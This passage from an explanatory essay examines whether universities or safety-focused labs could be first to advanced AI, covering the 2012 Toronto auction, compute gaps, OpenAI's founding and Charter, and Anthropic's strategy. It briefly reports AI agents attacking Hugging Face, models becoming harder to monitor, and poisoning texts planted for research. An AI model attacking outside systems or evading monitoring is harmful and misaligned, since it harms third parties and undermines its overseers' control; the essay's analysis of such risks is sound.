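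None of these studies tests whether a laboratory that rushes its announcements will also rush its safety tests. Hill and Stein measured the quality of research, not its danger, and no one has followed the same group of people from a rushed paper to a rushed safety decision. OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes with an unreleased model at a few days' notice, but NPR did not report that the company skipped a safety check to start them.

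The two kinds of haste meet in a few cases. The clearest is the insulin race, in which researchers who wanted to be first used a plasmid that the safety rules did not yet allow. Hill and Stein mention another, from the race for a COVID-19 vaccine, in which AstraZeneca accidentally gave some trial volunteers half a dose, probably because of extreme time pressure. The mistake weakened confidence in the trial's results and also meant that people were injected with the wrong dose. In both cases, however, money or an emergency added to the pressure, so neither shows the effect of competing for credit alone.

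Scientists racing for credit may be less careless when the systems they work on are dangerous. They may publish early because they know that someone can fix their mistakes, and they might slow down if the mistakes could not be fixed. The surveyed biologists planned to save a third of their time while giving up only a few percent of their checks, which suggests that people under pressure look for other savings first. Fermi's team withdrew the control rod a few inches at a time even though it was in a race.

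But Fermi's team stood next to the reactor, so its precautions protected the team itself. The evidence on credit is most worrying for precautions that benefit strangers, because biologists and AI companies have both been willing to shorten these. Many safety tests on AI models take weeks, and much of the harm they might prevent would fall on people outside the company. A company launching a product has revenue at stake as well as credit, which gives it a stronger reason to hurry than the biologists who submitted structures to the Protein Data Bank had.

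## University AI groups since 2012, and whether one could be first

In autumn 2012, a professor and two graduate students at the University of Toronto won a contest for programs that recognise what is in a photograph. They won by so much that within weeks some of the world's largest technology companies wanted to hire them. A university group had been first, but the university lost it about two months later.

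### The Toronto group and the auction

The professor was Geoffrey Hinton, and the students were Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. They had built a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers called parameters. It had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million photographs in a collection called ImageNet. Programs in the contest could make five guesses about each picture. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reported that all five of their program's guesses were wrong for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. They had trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

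Most researchers had given up on neural networks by then. Hinton's university had refused for years to let him hire a second professor in the subject, as Metz (2021) recounts in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*. Days after the group's paper came out, the Chinese company Baidu offered $12 million to hire Hinton and his two students for a few years. Hinton realised that companies would pay far more to buy a firm than to hire academics, so the three of them founded one, with no products and no plans to make any.

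They auctioned the firm by email that December, from a hotel room at a conference in Nevada. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then an obscure London start-up, bid for it. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, while the price was still rising, and chose Google because he cared more about finding the right home for the research than about getting the highest price.

The group won the contest by a wide margin. The prize was scientific credit, which the companies' bids then turned into money. Metz doesn't describe anyone keeping or dropping a safety precaution, and a program that labelled photographs didn't seem to need one. The university couldn't forbid the three people to leave. It could have made a counter-offer, but it took no part in the auction.

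Being first also gave the university no influence over what came next. Kai Yu, the Baidu researcher who had made the first approach, was content to lose the auction because his superiors had learned from the bidding how much neural networks were worth. Metz compares the auction to a starting gun, and the companies that bid, along with others that joined later, have been racing each other ever since.

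Andrew Ng had made a similar move before the contest. In 2010, while a professor at Stanford, he proposed that Google train neural networks on vast amounts of data, using a great deal of computing power. According to TIME, he suggested that this could lead to AGI. Google agreed, and Ng founded the Google Brain team. In 2014 he moved to Baidu, where he led a group of 1,300 people. A higher salary would probably not have kept him at Stanford, because his plan depended on data and machines that Google had.

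### How the research moved to companies

Hinton and Ng were early examples of a general movement from universities to industry. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured it in a 2023 article in *Science*. MIT IDE's summary, *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, gives their conclusion that industry increasingly dominates the three ingredients of modern AI research: computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. The table gives some of their figures.

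| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who took jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an author from industry | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of the time that industry, alone or with universities, held the best result on standard tests | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

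The figures for papers changed much less than those for models. Even in 2020, more than three-fifths of the papers at the leading conferences had no author from industry. Universities kept doing research but largely stopped building the largest models.

Public money did not keep pace. In 2021 the non-defence agencies of the US government allocated $1.5 billion to AI, the same amount Google's parent company spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. At Canada's national computing service for academics, demand for graphics processors, the chips that most AI research uses, grew 25-fold after 2013. In the years before the article, the service could meet only a fifth of that demand.

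In many fields, universities do the basic research and companies apply it, so universities lead at the start. Ahmed and his co-authors argue that AI isn't divided this way, because the same models are used for both. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and companies were using it almost immediately. A university therefore can't count on leading even the early stages.

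The gap has since widened. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them, companies and universities built five together, and a university built one on its own. Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand for their importance, so the list probably misses useful academic work that few people noticed. But it would certainly include a model that overtook the whole industry.

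Universities also make up a shrinking share of the groups that openly aim at AGI. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 72 active projects. Of these, 15 were at least partly academic, down from 21 of 70 in 2017, and 39 were at least partly in private companies. The number of academic projects fell mainly because project leaders retired or moved on to other work. Two of the four largest projects in 2020 were still academic, both attempts in Lausanne to simulate a brain. The other two were DeepMind and OpenAI.

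### Apertus and the gap in compute

Switzerland is a good test of what universities can do now, because it has a strong public supercomputer and, with Singapore, the most AI researchers per head in the world. In September 2025 two of its universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and its national supercomputing centre released a language model called Apertus. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger version as the first fully open model of its size. "Fully open" means that the developers published the training code, data preparation scripts and intermediate versions of the model, as well as the finished weights.

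That version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released two months before Apertus, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 80 times as much as Apertus. The Swiss group used up to 4,096 graphics processors. With the same processors running at the same speed, Grok 4 would have taken more than six and a half years for each month spent training Apertus. To train it in the same time as Apertus, the group would have needed about 325,000 processors. At $30,000 each, they would cost nearly $10 billion, not including buildings or electricity.

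According to Stanford HAI, the world's computing capacity for AI has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the compute used to train Apertus's successors grew at that rate, it would reach Grok 4's level in the spring of 2029. By then, the companies would have had almost four years to advance beyond Grok 4.

Data quality matters as well as compute. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group in Seattle, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4. It does about as well on several standard tests, which Stanford HAI attributes to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. This is good evidence that a small group can come close to an existing model for much less money. It is weaker evidence that such a group could be first, because companies can clean their data too and still have far more compute.

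### What universities are building together

On 8 October 2026 the White House announced a consortium of 15 universities in ten southern and central states that will build and share large computers for scientific research. The "SI" in its name stands for "super intelligence". Its members have already invested $1 billion between them, according to *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium* (Gregory, 2026; "UK" is the University of Kentucky). That is a large sum for universities, but about a tenth of the cost of the processors in the estimate above. Anthropic raised 81 times the consortium's $1 billion when it sold shares to the public a month after the announcement.

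The way universities share computers is as great an obstacle as the cost. A frontier training run occupies an enormous machine for months, during which nobody else can use it to study proteins or the climate. Fifteen universities that pool their computers to serve more scientists are unlikely to give the whole pool to one team.

The US National AI Research Resource has a similar purpose. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Science Foundation announced a centre to coordinate researchers' access to the resource's computers, data and models. Spreading computing time over many projects is a sensible way to support science, but a group that wants to be first needs that time concentrated on one project.

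California's plans are even more modest. The state's community colleges want $21 million next year for their own AI network, enough for 700 processors at the price assumed above. The University of California is considering something similar, although it has just signed another agreement to give its students ChatGPT. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) describes administrators who want to save money, protect their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They want an alternative to commercial chatbots, and none of them proposes to overtake OpenAI.

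Even people who want to remake the university around AI don't propose that one build advanced AI first. isolarii's *Plan for Public Intelligence* (2026), a manifesto from a small publisher, would make public universities the anchor of a new system of shared computing. But the plan would govern only the data that goes into AI models and leave the models to others.

### The case for a university

If a government or a very rich donor closed the gap, a university would have some advantages over a company, though each is smaller than it looks.

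A university has no shareholders. In Gan's model, the commercial prize is the main reason for haste, so a builder that could not collect it should be more patient. But the Toronto researchers, who had no shareholders either, founded a company in order to sell it, and the University of California held patents on its insulin work. A university could make its AI researchers give up patents and outside companies, but it could not stop them from resigning to join an existing company.

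Academics also publish what they find, but in Gan's model this removes the reasons to race only if every lab does it. A university that published while its rivals kept quiet would give them its lead. Publishing a finished model is also riskier than publishing an idea. Anyone can download Apertus and alter it, which matters little at its present level of ability. A developer that released a much more capable model the same way could never take it back.

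The best evidence that a university would serve the public comes from Apertus. Hernández-Cano and colleagues left out web pages whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect them, and they applied requests made by January 2025 to earlier copies of the web. They filtered out personal information and used a training method that ignores some of the words in each passage, so that the model can't easily reproduce its training text. The training data covered 1,811 languages, most of which have few paying customers, and about 40 percent of it was in languages other than English.

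Most of these precautions protect strangers, such as website owners and people whose addresses appear online. Biologists and AI companies in a hurry have been willing to give up such precautions, so it is encouraging that a university group added them. But the group also had a legal reason to do so, since it designed the model to comply with the data provisions of the EU's AI Act. And although it wanted to lead among fully open models, it wasn't racing for the frontier, so nobody knows whether it would still have thrown away useful data if a rival had been a few weeks behind.

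In their 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues found that most projects did little about the safety of AGI, and academic projects did especially little. The typical academic project stated an intellectual goal, such as understanding how minds work, and was not visibly working on safety. The projects that worked on safety and promised to benefit humanity were more often in companies. Companies have a commercial reason to make such promises, and a professor with four students may reasonably think the project doesn't need to worry about catastrophe yet. Still, the survey doesn't support the idea that academics are naturally more careful.

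Universities also have research ethics committees, and few companies have anything as well established. But these committees exist mainly to protect people who take part in experiments, and a training run has no participants. Under US federal rules on human subjects, the committees are also not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying what researchers learn, which account for nearly all the danger from advanced AI.

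A university could set up a different kind of board. Fitzgerald and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal for boards that would review AGI research. They think such boards still have a role, though a smaller one as academic projects become fewer. A board would need to control something the researchers needed. Otherwise they could withhold information from it, as Compton did with his university's president and the insulin researchers did with their biosafety committee. An AI board could avoid this problem if it controlled the supercomputer. The Apertus group needed a grant of time on a public machine, so whoever awards that time can already refuse a project.

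### Which objections money would remove

A shortage of compute is the easiest obstacle to remove with money, but it also matters where a university gets the compute. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI. A university that rented machines from Google would depend on a company it was trying to beat. If it bought its own, it would still depend on a chip supplier, but the supplier could not switch the machines off halfway through a training run.

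Money would also help a university recruit researchers. The Toronto group cost Google $44 million, and a university with billions to spend could match that. It could also offer computers like those that drew Ng to Google. Ahmed and his co-authors cite the Canada Research Chairs, a public programme that pays salaries and research costs, as a successful way to attract and keep leading researchers.

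Protecting the weights is harder. A model of Apertus's size takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a cheap portable drive. If Grok 4 has 90 times as many parameters as the OLMo model, it would need about six terabytes, which still fits on a single disk. At universities, many people share the same computers, and students and visitors come and go. The Swiss group didn't have to protect its weights because it released them publicly.

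A university could pay for a sealed building, guards and background checks. The University of California managed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, which had all three. But a group in such a building could not publish freely, teach ordinary students or discuss its results with visitors, which are the habits that made a university seem trustworthy. Outsiders would know as little about its work as they know about a company's.

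No amount of funding would remove the wish for credit, which made biologists rush their work on the most important proteins, and the first AGI would bring its builders more fame than any protein brought its discoverer. Changing the terms of funding might help more, as it seems to have done for the structural genomics groups. A funder could judge an AI group on the quality of its safety tests and promise to keep funding it even if someone else finished first.

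Whoever gave a university $10 billion for AI would expect some say in what it built and when, as the Army did after the Chicago reactor. A university rich enough to be first might therefore answer to a government or a donor much as a company answers to its investors. It would then lose much of the independence that was the reason for choosing a university.

### A breakthrough on a small budget

Perhaps a university could be first without the money if somebody there had an idea that made huge computers unnecessary. The Toronto group won with two graphics cards. Ng told TIME that larger transformers alone would not lead to AGI and that further technical breakthroughs were needed. If he is right, the next breakthrough could come from a university.

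But if a breakthrough still worked better with more compute, companies would soon take it over, as they did with the one in Toronto. They would read the paper, hire the researchers and run the method on machines thousands of times larger. If the researchers kept the idea secret instead, they would give up the credit that academics work for, and someone else might still think of it.

If the idea worked well enough on a few cheap processors, the university might finish first. Anyone who learned the method, including people with no interest in safety, could then build advanced AI too. The first group's care would protect the world only until a second group caught up, unless the first could use its system to prevent this. A university with that much power over everyone else would need far stronger supervision than any ethics committee provides.

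### Testing what others build

Ahmed and his co-authors want universities to be able to check companies' models, or to build alternatives in the public interest. They do not think universities need to produce any particular share of AI research. Checking models or building alternatives is a much more realistic aim, partly because testing a model takes far less compute than training one. Running a model with 3 trillion parameters on a billion tokens of test material takes at most about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of what the Swiss group used to train Apertus.

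Academics have done useful work of this kind. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face recognition systems made more mistakes with some groups of people than others. Klosowski, whose project builds tools for shared AI research, adds that universities and hospitals can find out whether a model works outside the place where its makers developed it.

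The main obstacle is access, because some abilities and faults appear only in very large models and academics can't learn about them from their own small ones. The developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 did not release the training code, and Stanford HAI warns that such secrecy limits outsiders' ability to check safety claims. A company can also let testers use a finished model without showing them how it trained the model or which earlier tests went badly.

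Fully open models are valuable for this reason even when far behind the frontier. Hernández-Cano and colleagues published versions of Apertus from different stages of its training, so anyone can study how a fault develops. They also planted texts in the training data for research on memorisation and on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips in material to make a model misbehave. A company would have little reason to plant such texts in the training data of a model it wanted to sell.

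Academic testers would have conflicts of interest too. Most new AI PhDs take jobs in industry, so a student who tests a company's model may hope to work there later. A university that buys ChatGPT for its students would be testing its own supplier if it tested OpenAI's models. Testers are also under pressure to publish first, and a hasty report that a model is safe could do more harm than no report. A funder could reduce these problems by paying for long-term posts, barring testers from moving directly to the companies they test, and rewarding them for repeating each other's work.

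A university that built the first advanced AI could choose not to release it. Testing a company's model would not give a university that choice, because it could only publish what it found. Those findings could stop a release only if the company had promised in advance to act on them or a regulator had the power to make it do so.

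## Labs founded so that a careful group would be first

A university that tests other people's models can only publish what it finds, but a group that builds the first advanced AI can decide what to do with it. Several people who worried about AI therefore founded laboratories of their own. Their reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI soon, whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will have a great influence on how things turn out.
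3. We would be more careful than the people who would otherwise be first.
4. So we should be first, or at least near the front.

The conclusion also depends on how a new competitor affects the others. Suppose the existing leader has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster if it wins, a careful newcomer has a 10 percent chance, and each is equally likely to win. If nobody's behaviour changes, the newcomer's arrival lowers the risk from 30 to 20 percent. But if competition makes both labs hurry and adds more than 10 percentage points to the risk from each, the world would have been safer without the newcomer. If the newcomer's example instead makes the existing leader more careful, the risk falls below 20 percent.

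### "Someone other than Google"

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). A month later Altman sent Musk a plan for a lab that would "create the first general AI", according to a list of trial exhibits compiled by The Verge (2026).

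Google already owned DeepMind, and Musk distrusted Google's co-founder Larry Page. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk testified Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life. Musk said this was why OpenAI existed. This is only his side of a private conversation.

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes many of the founders' emails. In one from November 2015, Altman proposed requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and mentioning this rule in the researchers' contracts.

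The published emails contain a lot about Google's resources and very little about its safety precautions, apart from a passing remark about the "fig leaf" at other institutions. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. He thought it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors" and wanted the lab to have a "high sense of urgency". Overestimating a rival is dangerous when haste is dangerous, as it was when Arthur Compton put a reactor under a football stand, though it may be a sensible rule for most businesses.

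### Who would control it

Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students in the Toronto group that won the 2012 image contest, was now a leader of OpenAI's research. In June 2017 he explained to Musk why a small lab could no longer keep up. A large computer cluster used to let Google run more experiments at once, but each one was no bigger than an academic could manage. Researchers had since learned to join hundreds of processors to run a single experiment a hundred times larger. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, and Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000.

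In a July email, Sutskever wrote that to be in the business of building "safe AGI", OpenAI needed the best AI results every year, a much larger cluster, more staff and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". None of the four is a safety precaution. The email was about resources, so this doesn't prove that Sutskever neglected safety, but it does show how quickly a plan to be careful and first can become only about being first.

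By then the founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to raise money. Musk wanted most of the shares, the post of chief executive and what he called "initial control". On 20 September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote to him that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which all three feared Demis Hassabis might create at DeepMind. They said it would therefore be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over.

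OpenAI published these emails while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to choose ones that made him look bad. But one email, which Musk wrote a week before the talks collapsed, partly supports him. He said that his control would "change quickly" and that he expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence over a 16-person board. Altman later testified that his co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to that control if he died. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman recalled Musk saying maybe he should pass it to his children.

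Whoever is right about Musk, the dispute exposed a weakness in the case for a careful builder. People may trust a group because of who runs it today, but somebody else may run it by the time it succeeds. In the same letter, Sutskever and Brockman, who worked at a nonprofit with about 55 employees, admitted that they had not pressed the question of control earlier because they were thinking about their own financial return in two or three years.

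### The promise to stop competing

In January 2018, Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground" and that it should try to remain a nonprofit. He added that it was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race" to build safe AGI.

That April OpenAI made this attitude a public promise in its Charter, which Clark (2018) presented to a congressional subcommittee on the company's behalf. OpenAI wrote that it feared a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

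The promise partly addresses the worry about adding a competitor. If OpenAI were close behind a careful leader, that leader would have less reason to skip precautions to stay ahead. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the promise and a cap on investors' returns as ways the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

But OpenAI also said in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because arguing for safety and good policy would not be enough. It therefore intended to keep competing until a careful rival was close to building advanced AI first.

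### Outside capital and Musk's lawsuit

Staying at the cutting edge took more money than donors would give. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Sutskever had estimated that AGI might need up to $10 billion of hardware, roughly 70 times the total donated. Musk left in February 2018, and that December he told the others to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

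In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that its nonprofit controlled and that capped investors' earnings. Microsoft invested that summer. OpenAI explained at the time that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so it would license some of its technology to Microsoft instead (quoted in Willison, 2026). Under an unusual clause in the agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison thinks the clause ended in April 2026.

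OpenAI went on to build products, and investors valued it at $852 billion by 2026. In 2025 it restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, after months of negotiation with California's attorney general. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that the nonprofit kept control and held a stake then worth $130 billion. The nonprofit can still overrule the company, but its wealth now depends on the company's success.

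Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI's leaders of breaking a promise to keep it a nonprofit. He asked for $150 billion and Altman's removal. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury of nine took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that under the verdict form, jurors were to skip that question if they found the claims late. Musk said he would appeal but had filed no notice by August. His competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft continued alongside mediation.

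OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that Musk had agreed in 2018 that the lab would probably need a for-profit arm. That weakens his claim to have been deceived, but it has no bearing on whether others who relied on the original mission were deceived. A donor who objects to a careful lab's change of direction has to notice early and sue quickly, and Musk waited too long even though he had helped found the lab.

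### Anthropic and the race to the top

Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a "middle way" between building AI recklessly fast and refusing to build it. If careful people refused, he writes, the world would lose AI's benefits or authoritarian states would build it. Anthropic was meant to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety in what he calls a "race to the top".

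In the essay's sequel, Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they may copy practices that attract good researchers and customers. If companies publish detailed risk analyses, the public can also oversee them better. He thinks these methods work best if Anthropic is in the lead, but still work if it is behind. His argument therefore depends less than Altman's on who finishes first.

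His main evidence comes from hiring. When recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done it, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since good researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But it is the recollection of a chief executive defending his strategy, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who replied to the essay, likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic. Other companies would then overestimate how much researchers care about it.

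A better example is embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to using them in September 2026, before any law or agreement required it, and OpenAI then did the same. Mowshowitz calls it an excellent commitment. But Anthropic's example may not have been OpenAI's only reason, because OpenAI also needed to reassure people after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

There is also a technical argument for staying at the front. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI claimed that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Amodei similarly thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, because the models of that time could not deceive or manipulate people to any significant degree. A safety group that only had old models might study the wrong problems. This is a good reason to give safety researchers access to the best models, but they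 could get it as embedded evaluators without building a competitor.

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top on safety, which encourages others to do the same. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the world gets dangerous AI sooner in exchange for insufficient precautions. He adds that Anthropic doesn't need to lead, since Amodei admits the race to the top also works from second place.

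In Anthropic's defence, Amodei writes that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes has. They disagree about whether Anthropic's presence has made its rivals more dangerous or less, and neither has measured it. The hiring stories and the evaluators show that Anthropic has some influence, but not that this influence outweighs the acceleration, which Amodei himself regards as a real downside.

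### New labs from old ones

When people leave a lab because they distrust it and start their own, the old lab usually carries on, so the result is one more competitor. OpenAI's founders set out to counter Google, and people who had worked at OpenAI or helped to found it later started four competitors. Anthropic was the first, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Sutskever, who had warned Musk about an AGI dictatorship, left to found Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Not all of these founders left over safety, but each departure added a group that wanted to build capable AI.

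Safe Superintelligence makes the purest version of the founders' argument. The company says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and it intends to keep safety ahead of capability as it improves both. With nothing else to sell, it should feel less pressure to release things early. However, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026), citing an article in The Economist, reports that it has raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. Its investors can expect little return unless it eventually builds something valuable, so it has only postponed commercial pressure.

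The Economist counted 29 such labs, which it called "neolabs", founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35 percent had released anything commercial. The frontier is less crowded than the count of 29 suggests. The average lab raised about $800 million, and all 29 together raised less than a third of what Anthropic did when it went public. Many also have goals other than safe superintelligence. Most will probably never get close enough to a frontier lab to scare it into cutting precautions, though people could have said the same of Anthropic in 2021.

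In the formal models, adding competitors generally makes each one less careful, and a group with no rivals has no reason to hurry. In January 2018 Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, believed that Google would make everyone else irrelevant without drastic action. If he was right, Google had no serious rival, and OpenAI helped create the close race its founders said they wanted to avoid.

A company with no rivals might be careful about accidents and still misuse its power, and OpenAI's founders feared a dictatorship at least as much as a race. Google was also unlikely to remain without rivals, because Baidu and other companies had been investing heavily since the Toronto auction, so OpenAI isn't solely to blame for the race. But Altman's belief that AI was "going to happen anyway" was partly self-fulfilling. Each group that acted on it hired more researchers and raised more money, which gave the next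 group better grounds for believing it.

### Whether anyone can tell who is careful

Even if several labs are more careful than Google, only one can be the most careful, and their founders are poor judges of which one it is. In July 2017 Sutskever predicted that by the end of August his colleagues would "completely solve" adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool an AI model. In January 2018 Brockman believed that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable.

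Founders' confidence about safety may partly reflect who chooses to found a lab. People who think safety is nearly impossible are unlikely to start a company to build advanced AI, so founders tend to think the problem is manageable, some of them because they have underestimated it. Even an honest and well-meaning founder's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a lab is safe.

A lab's stated aims are not much better as evidence, since it can rewrite them. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company eventually removed the word "safely". Incidents provide some evidence, but labs that look harder for problems may report more of them. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe. Safe Superintelligence is even harder to judge, because it has no product for outsiders to test.

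Embedded evaluators could help, because they would see how a lab trains its models as well as what it releases. Amodei calls them the key step in making promises verifiable. Mowshowitz reports that the labs have not yet given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because it would expose trade secrets. That is a normal concern for a company, but competition therefore limits the evidence outsiders need to tell which lab is careful.

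Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find this out in time. The promise gives no one outside the company a veto, since Anthropic's leaders would decide whether they still believed in the project.

### How close the Charter's promise came to applying

OpenAI is not known to have stopped competing with anyone under its 2018 promise. For years this was unremarkable, because hardly anyone thought a rival had an even chance of building AGI within two years. By late 2026 that condition was closer to being met. Altman has said that AGI will probably arrive "during this president's term", which ends in January 2029, according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. OpenAI wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that it expects AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its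 research by March 2028. By late 2026 Anthropic, which calls itself safety-conscious, had also caught up with OpenAI on public tests.

Whether this is enough depends on what "success" means. Suppose three labs are equally close to building AGI, and there is a 90 percent chance that at least one of them does so within two years. If success means building AGI first, each lab has a 30 percent chance, so OpenAI would not have to help anyone. If it means building AGI at all, two labs could each have a better than 50 percent chance, and if both had made the promise, each would have to stop and assist the other. The Charter's phrase "before we do" suggests the narrower meaning. On that reading, the promise applies when one careful rival is well ahead, but not in a close race, when the pressure to cut precautions is greatest.

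OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival was "value-aligned". Even if it wanted to keep the promise, competition law might prevent it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter labs from working together on safety. He discusses agreements to restrict output or divide a market. A deal in which one leading lab stops competing with another and helps it could look like either.

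In April 2026 Altman published *Our principles*, a new list of five principles that left out the Charter's promise to step aside. He wrote that OpenAI expected to collaborate at times with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until they had solved serious safety problems. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company had not formally withdrawn the promise. Altman said in the same post that he would be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain whether this promise, its best-known principle, still held.

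### A race without a sole winner

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published a statement in favour of common safety standards. The company rejected the idea of a race with a "sole winner" and favoured competition in which several firms can succeed. This was a change of emphasis from April, when The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* noted that Altman contrasted a few powerful companies with ordinary users who had access to AI, rather than with a variety of competing providers.

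If many companies can succeed, being first matters much less. OpenAI's founders wanted somebody other than Google to get there first because they feared what a single winner could do. Without a single winner, a careful group doesn't need to win, and the remaining reason to stay near the front is Amodei's argument about influence. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to say that many companies can succeed, now that Anthropic has caught up with it. And a company that hopes for many winners may not be able to bring them about, because if self-improvement ever made a small lead permanent, one lab would win regardless of its rivals' stated preferences.

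The statement also weakens the claim that one lab is more careful than the others. OpenAI complains that it increasingly has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. As an example, it cites September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". A lab that cannot see what its rivals do cannot know that it is more careful than they are, and it may be racing against a group that is just as careful.

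OpenAI adds that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. In 2015 Altman wanted a new lab because he thought nobody could stop AI, but this commitment would make sense only if the leading labs could stop and each could trust the others to do so.

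## How competition changed safety testing and promises at AI companies

OpenAI says it knows little about its rivals' precautions, and outsiders know just as little about OpenAI's. Companies don't normally publish how many hours they spent testing a model, or when they would have launched it without competition. Evidence of rivalry's effect comes from company documents, named witnesses, and unnamed employees. An admission in a company document is strong evidence because the company had good reason to leave it out, but a company's account of its own restraint needs more checking. Unnamed employees may know the most, but readers can't judge their motives or tell whether two newspapers spoke to the same person.

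### The months after ChatGPT

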